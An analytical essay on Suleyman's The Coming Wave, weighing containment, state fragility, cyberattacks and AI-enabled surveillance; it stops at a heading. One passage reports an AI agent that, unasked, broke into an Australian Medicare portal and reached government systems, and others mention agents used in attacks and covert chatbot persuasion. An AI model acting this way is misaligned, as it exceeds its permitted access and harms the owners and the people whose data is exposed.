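# Mustafa Suleyman's "narrow path" between technological catastrophe and mass surveillance

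## The dilemma in The Coming Wave and the state's "grand bargain"

Mustafa Suleyman is a technology executive who co-founded the artificial intelligence (AI) company DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. He later became a vice president at Google, co-founded Inflection AI, and now runs Microsoft AI. *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he wrote with the writer and publisher Michael Bhaskar and narrates in the first person, sets out his view of where AI and biotechnology are taking the world. The title is Suleyman's name for a group of related technologies centred on AI and synthetic biology, which is the design of new organisms or the redesign of existing biological systems.

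The book's four parts cover how technologies spread, what is new about the latest ones, what they will do to the nation-state, and what to do about it. Its central term is containment, the ability to monitor, limit, control and if necessary shut down a technology. The glossary defines the dilemma as the growing likelihood that new technologies, or even their absence, will lead to catastrophe, dystopia or both. Dystopia here means authoritarian rule backed by pervasive surveillance. The narrow path is a balance between openness and closure that avoids both catastrophe and dystopia.

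### The argument in steps

1. Useful technologies get cheaper and easier to use, and so they spread.
2. AI and synthetic biology will spread too, and four features make them harder to contain than anything before.
3. Competition between states, the pursuit of profit and a culture of open research keep development going, whatever any one government or company decides.
4. If these tools spread freely, someone will sooner or later cause a catastrophe with them, on purpose or by accident.
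5. If states control the tools tightly enough to prevent that, they will need surveillance on a dystopian scale.
6. If societies stop developing new technology, they stagnate and risk collapse.
7. That leaves only the narrow path, and it gets narrower as the tools become cheaper and more powerful.

### Do useful technologies always spread?

Suleyman treats the spread of technology as close to a law of history. In *Containment for AI*, Suleyman (2024) gives figures for two of his favourite cases. In the 1440s Johannes Gutenberg had the only printing press in Europe, and fifty years later the continent had about 1,000. Carl Benz had sold just 69 cars eight years after he invented the first practical automobile in 1885. A little over a century later the world had more than two billion internal combustion engines. Suleyman is slightly more careful in the book, where he writes that "almost every"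 foundational technology spreads, than in the article, which omits the "almost".

P2P Foundation's *Technological Containment*, a paraphrase of the book, lists past resistance to the printing press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle (a weaving device), and the general resistance to foreign technology under Japan's Tokugawa shoguns and China's Qianlong emperor. None of these efforts worked in the long run. Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force, in a review titled *The Coming Wave*, adds the Ottoman Empire's failed limits on printing and complains that such a record undercuts Suleyman's call to action. But the Tokugawa restrictions lasted some two centuries, and anyone worried about AI over the next twenty years would consider a delay that long a success.

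Nuclear weapons are a difficult case for Suleyman's argument. Only the United States has used them, twice, in 1945, and arsenals are well below their 1980s peak. Suleyman grants this in his 2024 article but calls them "at best a very partial and uneasy exception". He points to the thousands of warheads still deployed, the states still trying to build them, and a record of accidents and close calls, from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to nuclear material that disappeared from a US government employee's car in 2017.

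This reply confuses how widely a technology spreads with how safely its owners look after it. Close calls are evidence that nuclear weapons are dangerous in the hands of those who have them, but not that the weapons spread the way printing presses did. After eight decades, only nine states have them, which makes nuclear weapons a bigger exception to the spread of technology than Suleyman allows. He is right, though, that nobody has managed containment in his full sense, which includes the power to shut a technology down.

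It is unclear how far the nuclear case applies to AI. Building a nuclear weapon takes the resources of a state, and survival8 (2026), a blog that summarizes the book chapter by chapter, notes that such a weapon has a specific purpose while a computer has any number of uses. Still, the nuclear case is evidence against the idea that technology spreads simply because of its nature. Its spread also depends on how much it costs, how many people want it, and whether powerful states work to keep it scarce.

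Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs make a broader complaint in *AI's Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), writing that professional historians of technology would criticise the wave metaphor as simplistic. They cite no historians and don't develop the point, but it is a fair one. The metaphor presents new technology as a natural force, which makes attempts to restrict it look futile, so a reader who accepts it has already conceded most of the argument. Suleyman partly agrees with the criticism. In chapter 3, he and Bhaskar describe everything about a given technology as contingent, the product of chance and of particular local, cultural, institutional and economic circumstances. A historian would say roughly the same, and it is hard to reconcile with talk of immutable laws.

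The claim that foundational technologies spread also has a selection problem. The glossary defines a wave as the global spread of a generation of technology built around a new general-purpose one, and the book cites a study that counts just 24 general-purpose technologies in human history. A technology that stayed rare would never have made the list, so the claim is partly true by definition. A more modest version still holds, which is that cheap, useful things that many people want usually spread unless somebody powerful works hard to stop them. That is enough for the rest of the argument, provided AI and synthetic biology are things of that kind.

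### Why these technologies are harder to contain

Suleyman thinks they are, and gives four features as his reason.

Asymmetry means that a small, cheap input can have a very large effect. Suleyman's example is the armoured column that Russia sent towards Kyiv in 2022. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *The Coming Wave*, an improvised group of Ukrainian software engineers, drone hobbyists and soldiers rigged drones with small explosives and took out vehicles and a supply base. Drones may not fully explain the column's failure, but the difference in price is enough to show the asymmetry. The United States and Israel have been using missiles that cost $3 million against cheap drones.

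Suleyman calls the speed of improvement "hyper-evolution". In early 2024 he said the computation used to train large AI models had grown a billionfold in a decade, which means it doubled about every four months. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every two years, gives a factor of 32 over the same period. Suleyman expects similar speed in the physical world, as researchers design molecules and materials on computers first. That is more speculative, because cells and factories are slower than simulations.

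Suleyman uses "omni-use" to mean something broader than "dual use", the standard term for technology with both civilian and military applications. survival8's *The Four Forces Making This Wave Different (Ch7)* (2026) gives the example of a deep learning system that can discover antibiotics and identify lethal toxins equally well. A regulator that banned the system to stop the search for toxins would also lose the antibiotics.

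Autonomy is the capacity to act without a person approving each step, as a self-driving car does. Suleyman's extreme case is the "gorilla problem". Gorillas are stronger than humans, but humans contain them because humans are more intelligent. A machine more intelligent than people might be able to contain people in the same way. His dilemma does not depend on this happening soon. Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, summarise his view at the time as being that AI acting on its own against human intentions was perhaps a decade away, and that the nearer danger was powerful tools in the hands of small groups. If he underestimated the danger from autonomous AI, the case for containment is stronger.

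### The 2023 forecast

In 2023, Suleyman wrote that AI looked set to reach human-level performance across "a very wide range of tasks" within three years, a period that ended in 2026. He called this a big claim.

His prediction was about right for work done at a computer. The strongest models of December 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. His wording allowed for exceptions, since he wrote of a very wide range of tasks rather than all of them. His glossary reserves the term artificial general intelligence for AI that beats the smartest humans at all cognitive skills.

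In their summary of *The Coming Wave*, Bhaskar and Suleyman also expected "artificial capable intelligence", AI that achieves a wide range of goals on its own, within two to five years. Their proposed test was whether an AI could make a million dollars on the internet by itself. In 2025 this looked some way off. Suleyman told Bloomberg (2025) that Microsoft's agent for browsing and shopping "doesn't always get it right" and was not yet generally available. Agents have improved a lot since, and the forecast period runs until 2028.

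His record on timing gives some weight to the worry about hyper-evolution. A government that takes five years to write a rule will apply it to technology that did not exist when drafting began.

### Why nobody stops

A determined government could overcome speed alone, but Suleyman claims that no government will be determined enough, because too many people gain from carrying on.

He starts with rivalry between states. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a top player of the board game Go in Seoul, then beat the world's number one, Ke Jie, in Wuzhen in China the following year. SuperSummary reports that Suleyman calls this China's "Sputnik moment", after the satellite launch that shocked the United States in 1957. China then announced a strategy to lead the world in AI by 2030. Governments assume that their rivals are already racing, so they race too, which makes the assumption true. Money is another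 incentive, and one forecast in the book has AI adding $15.7 trillion to the global economy by 2030. Researchers also build their careers on publication and citation, so much of their data, code and method is public. In *How the AI revolution will reshape the world*, Suleyman (2023) described an age in which developers open-source the most powerful technologies within months. Chapter 8 adds ego and the wish to solve problems such as climate change and food shortages.

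The arms race is a stronger part of the case than the history of printing presses, because it explains why a country that sees the danger may still press on. Suleyman and Bhaskar write that "advantage and control point in opposing directions." But some of these incentives are easier to overcome than others. A company can stop publishing its methods without losing profit or falling behind rivals, and it might even gain. That secrecy would slow the spread of AI but not its development.

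### Catastrophe, dystopia or stagnation

Suleyman's catastrophes include AI-assisted cyberattacks, automated wars and engineered pandemics. He accepts that each may be unlikely but argues that even a slim chance of something so bad needs urgent attention. His dilemma makes a stronger claim, that "sooner or later" the technology leads to one bad outcome or the other. That claim assumes the yearly risk does not fall away. A hypothetical one per cent chance of catastrophe each year gives a chance of about 63 per cent over a century, but if defences improve and the yearly chance shrinks fast enough, the total can stay small indefinitely. Suleyman gives no figures. He expects risks to pile up as the tools get cheaper, and this half of the dilemma depends on whether he is right.

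The other half of the dilemma is that frightened governments, Suleyman thinks, would respond by watching everyone all the time to keep dangerous tools out of the wrong hands. He and Bhaskar also describe a "worst of all worlds" in which surveillance is repressive but patchy, so people lose their freedom and the catastrophe happens anyway.

Suleyman doubts that states or companies would voluntarily give up building such valuable technology. He also thinks that doing so would be a mistake, because "technologically stagnant societies are historically unstable and prone to collapse". In his view, they lose the capacity to solve problems such as climate change, ageing populations and food supply. Chapter 1 offers no historical cases to support this claim. The argument also applies mainly to a broad halt. In chapter 12 he considers a moratorium on technology itself, but a society that paused only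 the largest AI models and carried on with vaccines, batteries and everything else would hardly be stagnant. He might reply that AI is different, since he calls it the technology behind technology, and that a pause would slow all the rest. That would be a serious drawback, but far short of collapse. The arms race is still his better argument against a narrow pause.

Joshua Huminski, in Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in Their Box* (2023), reduces the choice to halting progress, leaving it unfettered, or containing it. This oversimplifies the book, because Suleyman considers containment unsafe too. If pursued hard enough, it turns into the surveillance state.

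### "Not possible" and "must be possible"

Chapter 1 of *The Coming Wave* is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", and Chapter 13 is titled "Containment Must Be Possible". Mitcham and Fuchs estimate that three quarters of the book supports the pessimistic title, with reminders of the hopeful one scattered throughout.

The titles are consistent. When Suleyman writes in chapter 13 that containment is "not possible in our current world", he is describing present conditions. "Must be possible" is a demand that people change those conditions because the stakes are so high. He offers his ten steps as a way of doing so and admits that they might fail. The need for containment is not evidence that it can be achieved, and Worley objects that Suleyman proposes measures he himself concedes are unrealistic.

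Some of the trouble comes from the word "containment", whose meaning shifts during the book. In chapter 3, Suleyman and Bhaskar say it includes, in some circumstances, the ability to stop a technology from spreading in the first place. By chapter 13, a technology is contained if people know how it can fail and manage and mitigate those failures. Civil aviation meets the later standard pretty well but completely fails the earlier one. It is much easier to believe that containment must be possible if it means something like air safety. But Suleyman accepts that this weaker standard isn't enough for the worst cases, such as rogue AI malware and engineered pathogens, which need to be sealed off.

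Suleyman attributes the view that his warnings are overblown to "pessimism aversion", a tendency, strongest among elites, to play down accounts of the future that seem too negative. He illustrates it with a seminar shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, where a professor claimed that one person probably already had the capacity to kill a billion people with a synthetic pathogen. Others in the room protested that such diseases were surely difficult to create, and that someone could lock down the databases and secure the hardware. Suleyman presents this reaction as denial. It may have been, but the protests were claims about biology and security, and their truth doesn't depend on the mood of the people making them. Mitcham and Fuchs ask whether Suleyman's own hope for effective global rules is pessimism aversion as well.

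### The grand bargain

Suleyman looks to the nation-state to change these conditions, and he explains what he is asking of it through the "grand bargain" of chapter 9. This is his name for the arrangement on which modern states already rest, a version of what philosophers call the social contract. He proposes treaties separately, among his ten steps.

Under the bargain, citizens give up the right to use force themselves, leave policing and war to the state, and accept the resulting concentration of power. In return, they expect order and public services. The glossary adds a less familiar expectation, that the state will harness new technologies while minimizing their harmful side effects. On this reading, a government that lets a dangerous technology spread unchecked has broken the bargain, much as if it had let the streets become unsafe.

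*The Grand Bargain (Ch9)* (2026), survival8's account of the chapter, reports that the arrangement has largely worked for five centuries. It depends on balance, because a state with too much unchecked power becomes a tyranny and one with too little power slides into paralysis and decay. Suleyman expects the new technologies to push states in both directions. Some democracies would become "zombie" governments that keep their outward forms while their services deteriorate. Other states would become "supercharged Leviathans" with more control than any past dictatorship had.

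He thinks trust in the bargain was failing well before any of this. Some of his evidence is personal. He watched people supposedly on the same side fail to agree at the UN climate negotiations in Copenhagen, and saw the inertia of London's city government, while Facebook grew to 100 million users in a few years. The rest is statistical. SuperSummary's *Chapters 9-12 Summary & Analysis* notes his point that since 2010 more countries have declined on measures of democracy than improved, and that trust in government has eroded, particularly in America. To argue that inequality feeds the resentment, Suleyman and Bhaskar write that the share of US national income going to the top 1 per cent almost doubled between 1980 and 2021, and cite data from more than 100 countries in which lower social mobility goes with more riots, strikes, assassinations and civil wars. These are correlations, and many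 of the details are American. The evidence makes a reasonable case that many democracies are under strain, but a weaker one that they are near breaking point.

Suleyman still relies on the nation-state because he sees no other candidate. Chapter 8 ends by calling it the only entity that could "perhaps" contain the wave, since it anchors the political system and takes final responsibility for the technologies a society produces. He rejects the idea that technology has made the state obsolete, and cites Syria as an example of what state collapse is really like. In *Containing AI In Open Societies*, Gardels notes that this view separates Suleyman from Silicon Valley's libertarians. Gardels also observes that the technologies that need governing erode the legitimacy of any authority that might govern them.

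Suleyman had said much the same in *Policymakers need a plan to contain AI or risk dire consequences*, a PoliticsHome article he wrote before the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. He argued that power has been spreading out from its traditional centres for 500 years, and that its "cost" is about to fall so steeply that the foundations of the nation-state are at risk. The bargain depends on the state being able to do things its citizens cannot. Once anyone can buy abilities that only governments and billionaires used to have, citizens have less reason to keep their side of it.

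Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), in a review titled *The Coming Wave*, agree with Suleyman that containment is a problem but disagree about who should solve it. They argue that no single country could rationally expect to contain technologies that almost anyone will be able to use, so containment has to be international and states would have to give up some sovereignty. Suleyman's proposals already include treaties, but the objection still holds because, by his own account, the governments he wants to hold the technology back are racing to have it first. The powers they would need to contain it are also the ones he fears in a dystopia. He is asking for a state strong enough to contain AI and restrained enough to stop there, at a time when he expects AI to be weakening states.

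## Five ways the new technologies could weaken the state

Suleyman explains how AI would weaken states in chapter 10, "Fragility Amplifiers". The glossary defines the term as uses and effects of the new technologies that will shake the "already brittle foundations" of the nation-state. His cases range from cyberattacks to unemployment, but they all work the same way. The internet made information easier to spread, and Suleyman and Bhaskar write that the coming wave "reduces the costs of acting on it". For example, someone who reads about a flaw in a hospital's software can now send an AI agent to exploit it.

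The cost matters because it affects how many people have the means to cause mass harm. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would cause such harm if they had the means. If 10,000 people have the means, there is about a 1 per cent chance that at least one of them would cause it. If 100 million people have the means, about 100 of them would. The state then has to prevent or repair the harm, because keeping order is its side of the grand bargain.

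The calculation assumes that cheaper tools do not change people's motives. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges that AI is unlikely to change hackers' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. The calculation also leaves out defence. Tools get cheaper for police forces, hospitals and software companies too, so falling costs weaken a state only where causing harm gets cheaper faster than preventing it.

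### Cyberattack

On 12 May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry began locking computers around the world and demanding a ransom to unlock them. It used a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Fortune's *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (2017) reports that the US National Security Agency had built a hacking tool around that flaw, and that a group called the Shadow Brokers obtained and published the tool. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) was not a specific target, but it suffered badly. survival8's *Fragility Amplifiers* (2026) reports that Suleyman opens the chapter with the attack.

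The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services. The attack locked 34 of them out of their devices, while others shut down their own systems as a precaution. NHS England estimated that it led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments, and five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. No NHS organisation paid the ransom. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) puts the cost at roughly £92 million, of which £72 million went on IT work after the attack. The department thought that WannaCry had disrupted about 1 per cent of care for a week.

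Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019) analysed hospital records in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*. Infected hospitals admitted about 6 per cent fewer patients in the week of the attack and lost activity worth £5.9 million, but activity across all trusts did not change significantly. The researchers found no increase in deaths, but they call mortality a crude measure of harm and note that at least 139 urgent appointments for suspected cancer were cancelled.

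WannaCry left the state unable to keep its promise of public services for about a week, and then the NHS recovered. The NHS was lucky that a security researcher activated a kill switch on the first evening. Suleyman worries about a worm that rewrites itself as it spreads, which a single kill switch might not stop.

WannaCry is weaker evidence that power is passing from states to individuals, because a government made the tool it used and the UK Foreign Office blamed the attack on North Korean hackers known as the Lazarus Group.

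Events in 2026 are closer to what Suleyman predicted. In September, software makers were already issuing patches at record rates, but *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported no comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were guiding AI agents through break-ins with software that security teams had originally designed to test their own defences. They ran it on cheap open models or on other models, using illegally resold access.

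Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker chose the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without explaining how. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. An attacker who can delegate this much work needs far less skill than one who does it by hand.

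The NCSC added that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The same was true of WannaCry, so this offers only limited reassurance. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had sent alerts in March and April 2017 telling trusts to patch their systems. It had also inspected security at 88 trusts, and none had passed. Organisations with poor security could go unharmed for years when attackers had to search for each weakness themselves. In November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that this was ending (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

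For now, the attack software makes a lot of noise on a network and is easy to detect, which helps defenders. But *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's warning that later versions may be stealthier. The models are also still improving. According to *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026), the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" on 1 December, after two models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute.

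Governments still seem to be behind most of the serious attacks. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, and believed that about three quarters of them had links to states. The figure may understate what criminals are now doing, because that year ended before the autumn rise and hostile governments are more drawn to power grids than to small businesses. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that individuals have already caught up with states.

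### Autonomous weapons

In November 2020 a machine gun on a parked pickup truck killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's leading nuclear scientist, on a road east of Tehran. Survival8 reports that Suleyman treats the killing as a preview of a world in which lethal force is cheap, attackers are hard to identify and deterrence weakens. Such a world would threaten the state's monopoly on force, its most basic promise.

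The details don't fit this very well. Ronen Bergman and Farnaz Fassihi reported in The New York Times in 2021 that Israeli agents had smuggled the gun into Iran in pieces, and that a marksman in another country fired it over a satellite link. Software corrected his aim for the delay in the signal, the shaking of the truck and the speed of Fakhrizadeh's car. A person chose the target and pulled the trigger, so the gun was a remote-controlled weapon that used some AI. One of the world's most capable intelligence services ran the operation. Iran failed to protect an important citizen inside its own borders, but states have been assassinating people in other countries for centuries.

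The killing would support Suleyman's case if groups without an intelligence service could soon do something similar. Small drones are better evidence of what such groups can do. In August 2025, at least 12 officers died when a police helicopter went down in Antioquia, Colombia. Officials blamed a drone attack by an armed group. Such a helicopter costs millions of dollars, and armed groups can adapt commercial drones for a tiny fraction of that.

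Colombia had been fighting armed groups for about sixty years before those groups had drones, and it had never fully controlled its countryside. The word "amplifier" fits quite well here, since drones made an old weakness worse. Colombia's experience doesn't show that a state with firm control of its territory is about to lose it, and it provides little evidence about autonomy, because a drone with a human pilot is dangerous enough.

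### Accidents

Some of the shocks Suleyman describes are accidents rather than attacks. He argues that even high-security laboratories leak, and that accidents will become more dangerous as powerful biological tools spread to more people. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease, which affects livestock, escaped from a research site at Pirbright in southern England.

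Suleyman is especially worried about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more transmissible or harmful in order to study it. In 2011, for instance, two teams announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. Suleyman and Bhaskar compare such work to "playing with the nuclear trigger".

A laboratory leak would break the state's promise to keep people safe, and often the state would have funded the research. Funding gives the state some control. In May 2025, for example, the US government ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. But a funding pause does not stop privately financed laboratories, which would multiply if Suleyman is right about falling costs. The Sverdlovsk and Pirbright leaks show that careful institutions make mistakes, but they involved neither AI nor home laboratories, so his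 claim that the danger is growing is still a forecast.

A newer kind of accident happened in Australia on 18 June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026), and nobody seems to have asked it to break in. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the agent opened public and non-public files. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on press reports and OpenAI's own account, the agent found that it could make the server run its instructions through a public reporting page, without a password. It reached four government systems.

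OpenAI found the breach in mid-August, while reviewing old activity after a different incident. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a public inbox. Officials read the email the next day but did not tell Australia's signals intelligence agency until 15 September, or ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that he still called the incident unacceptable and raised it in a speech at the United Nations.

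This incident did much less harm than Sverdlovsk, but it is better evidence for Suleyman's argument because it involved the technology he is writing about and resulted from autonomy, one of his four features. Citizens expect the state to limit the side effects of new technology, but the state didn't know about this one until a company told it. According to Martin's September article, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, as well as OpenAI, reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

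### Synthetic media and persuasion

Suleyman also warns of an "Infocalypse", a moment when anyone can produce convincing fake video and audio and people lose trust in a shared reality. Forgers could manipulate elections, unsettle financial markets and inflame social divisions. This would make it harder for the state to keep the order it promises and would hurt democracies most, because they need the losers of an election to trust the vote count.

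Criminals have already used fake video to commit fraud. The engineering firm Arup confirmed in 2024 that an employee in Hong Kong had sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues. A large company can survive such a loss, and Suleyman's political fear depends more on whether AI can change what voters believe. The results of two 2026 experiments on this question seem to conflict.

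*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result matters because people who tell a researcher they have changed their minds may not act on it.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to secret propaganda in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single, openly persuasive conversation.

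The results are compatible, because AI argues very well when people choose to listen to it and much less well when it has to work its arguments into conversations about other things. The covert chatbot may also have had few chances to argue, since most people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot. The results are fairly reassuring about hidden manipulation, although an effect of 1 point could still decide a close election if it carried over to votes. Open persuasion looks like the larger risk. A state can regulate it more easily because people can see it happening, but a democracy can hardly ban people from hearing good arguments.

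Neither experiment tested the Infocalypse itself. Suleyman is describing a loss of trust, and a person can stop believing any video they see without changing any of their political opinions.

### Automation

Suleyman expects AI to replace office work as well as manual work, and to displace millions of people. According to Survival8's account of the chapter, he thinks that even if new jobs appear, as some economists expect, the change will be too fast and too large for workers to adjust smoothly. Governments would collect less tax just as more people needed benefits, so the state would struggle to pay for public services when citizens felt least secure.

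The fiscal argument is incomplete. Across rich countries, roughly half of tax revenue comes from personal income tax and social security contributions, so mass unemployment would reduce revenue. But if AI makes the economy more productive, the money still exists, mostly as company profits and investors' gains, which a government could tax more heavily. It might fail to, because companies can move profits abroad and lobby against new taxes, but the shortfall would then be due as much to politics as to technology.

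Early evidence on jobs is mixed. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) combined official employment records with surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. It found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady.

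If companies are hiring fewer beginners while keeping experienced staff, the damage would show up slowly and be easy to miss in national averages. It would still be far from a collapse in tax revenue. Both studies also use data from before the much more capable agents of 2026, so they are a poor guide to how those agents will affect employment. Nor do they support the claim that disruption has already arrived on the scale Suleyman expects.

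### Do the shocks compound?

Any one of these shocks might be manageable. But Suleyman argues that they will arrive together and make one another worse, because they all result from power becoming easier to obtain.

Shocks can overlap simply because they are frequent, even if they are unrelated. Suppose that shocks come at random and a state needs a year to recover from each. If there is one shock every five years on average, the chance that another arrives before the state has recovered is about 18 per cent. If there are two a year on average, the chance is about 86 per cent. A state that recovers well from rare shocks can therefore end up in permanent crisis if they become common.

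It is harder to show that the shocks make one another worse. Suleyman's account suggests plausible chains, such as job losses reducing the tax revenue available to repair hospital computers, but none of the cases above shows one happening. One real interaction comes from cyber defence. Johnson writes that American policymakers have been dealing with outages that seem to result partly from widespread patching of flaws found by AI.

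A shock can also make later shocks milder. After WannaCry, the health department planned to spend over £250 million on national cyber security by 2021, far more than its estimate of the attack's cost. Johnson reports that Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency, compares the coming years of hacking and patching to a forest fire that does widespread damage but clears the undergrowth that makes such fires dangerous.

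Worley argues in his Air University review that Suleyman overstates the threat by concentrating on worst cases and neglecting how societies gradually adapt to technology. The recovery from WannaCry supports this criticism, since the NHS lost about a week and came back with better defences. Australia's breach did little direct harm, and the political and economic disasters remain predictions. Colombia is a worse case, because people died and the armed groups still have their drones, but the state is far from collapse.

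Worley was writing in early 2024, though, and his objection has since become weaker on cyberattacks. Martin still reported no comparable rise in attacks in September, but about two months later the NCSC announced a marked one. Gradual adaptation works only if there is enough time between shocks, and the NHS's spending after WannaCry ran over several years. Governments also need to know that something has gone wrong, which Australia's government did not know for 84 days.

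## How fear of catastrophe could lead to mass surveillance

Suleyman's argument that fear of catastrophe could lead to mass surveillance begins with the seminar where a professor said that one person could probably kill a billion people. The professor argued that the equipment was getting cheaper and that people could teach themselves to use it, so a killer would need only the motivation. Suleyman and Bhaskar write that everyone then went out to dinner and chatted as normal, including Suleyman, who had been too shaken to speak during the discussion.

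If the professor was right, a government cannot keep people safe by watching only hostile states and known terrorist groups. It also has to worry about anyone with the skills, and nearly all of those people are students, doctors and researchers who mean no harm. Their equipment would look much like a killer's, so the government could only guess at their intent from what they read, buy, write and say to their friends.

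In chapter 12, Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that controlling a technology ultimately means controlling the people and societies behind it. They expect that once disasters happen or become impossible to ignore, the debate will change and people will accept less freedom in exchange for security.

Chapter 1 more cautiously predicts that "some countries" will turn to authoritarian controls, which "could become part of a drift" towards mass surveillance. Yet Suleyman's dilemma is that technology leads to catastrophe or dystopia "sooner or later". This also assumes that countries which refuse mass surveillance will suffer the catastrophe instead.

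The seminar also fits the prediction poorly, because in Suleyman's telling nobody in the room called for mass surveillance, only for controls on databases and hardware. If pessimism aversion is as common as Suleyman thinks, fear of something that has never happened won't persuade governments to watch everyone. That would probably take a disaster or a very near miss.

### Why the number of capable people matters

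Adapting the earlier calculation about cheap tools to yearly risk shows why a government might want to watch so many people. Neither calculation is Suleyman's. Suppose each person able to cause a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year, independently of the others. With 1,000 such people, the yearly risk of at least one catastrophe is about 0.1 per cent. With a million, it is about 63 per cent, although each person is no more dangerous.

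To bring the risk back down to 0.1 per cent, the authorities would have to stop about 999 out of every 1,000 attempts. Ordinary policing falls far short of that because it relies heavily on the threat of punishment, which doesn't deter people who are willing to die. The police would have to step in before the crime, so they would need to know about almost everyone who might commit it.

The result depends on an invented figure for the chance per person. If that chance were one in a billion, a million capable people would pose a yearly risk of only 0.1 per cent. The number of capable people is uncertain too, because owning equipment is not the same as being able to kill with it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money, but nobody is known to have died when it released anthrax in Tokyo in 1993. That failure would be weaker evidence that future attempts would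 fail if AI could coach people through the difficult parts.

### How AI makes watching affordable

Surveillance used to take a lot of labour. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had roughly 91,000 staff and 189,000 informants for a population of about 16 million. Chapter 11, excerpted in Scroll.in's *A new book shows how the Covid 19 pandemic exacerbated digital surveillance*, argues that twentieth-century totalitarian governments failed because their tools weren't good enough to make society fully "legible" to them.

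Suleyman thinks AI could change this, and he describes an ordinary day in a city like London to show how much of the work is already done. Phones log people's movements, cameras film them hundreds of times, office software measures their productivity, and supermarkets record what they buy for dinner. He writes that the only step left is to join the databases together.

Combining sources of surveillance data would achieve little if nobody could analyse the result. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, argues that this limit used to protect people. He worked on The Guardian's coverage of Edward Snowden's leaks about the US National Security Agency, which was collecting far more data than it could analyse in real time. When the agency had to justify its programme to Congress, the success it cited was catching a single $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab.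 Ball thinks language models have removed that limit, so pervasive surveillance now depends only on policy and budgets.

Suleyman is probably right that AI can read everything. But finding a person's messages about a protest is much easier than working out which biology student is planning a massacre. Protests are common, and their organisers have to tell people about them. A lone killer can keep quiet, and an AI system would have few past cases to learn from.

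### False alarms and missed attackers

In a second example, also not Suleyman's, a government monitors 10 million people, of whom 10 are dangerous. Its system catches 99 per cent of the dangerous people and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, which is far better than any known method of predicting rare violence. The system would still flag about 100,000 harmless people along with about 10 dangerous ones, so only about one flagged person in 10,000 would be a threat.

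An alarm could lead to a second check rather than an arrest. If that check were independent and equally accurate, it would cut the false alarms to about 1,000 and still catch nearly all the dangerous people. But the checks would be hard to keep independent. For example, both would flag a researcher who studies deadly viruses, for the same innocent reasons.

Even this system has about a 10 per cent chance of missing at least one of the 10. If it covers only 70 per cent of the population, perhaps because some people avoid carrying phones or some regions have few cameras, that chance rises to about 97 per cent, and the system would still produce about 70,000 false alarms.

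The illustration suggests that what Suleyman and Bhaskar call the "worst of all worlds", in which patchy surveillance brings both dystopia and catastrophe, is more than a remote possibility. A government can frighten and punish many people with an unreliable system, but it needs a nearly perfect one to stop a handful of determined killers. It would have the unreliable system for a long time before it managed to build a nearly perfect one.

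### Bostrom's vulnerable world

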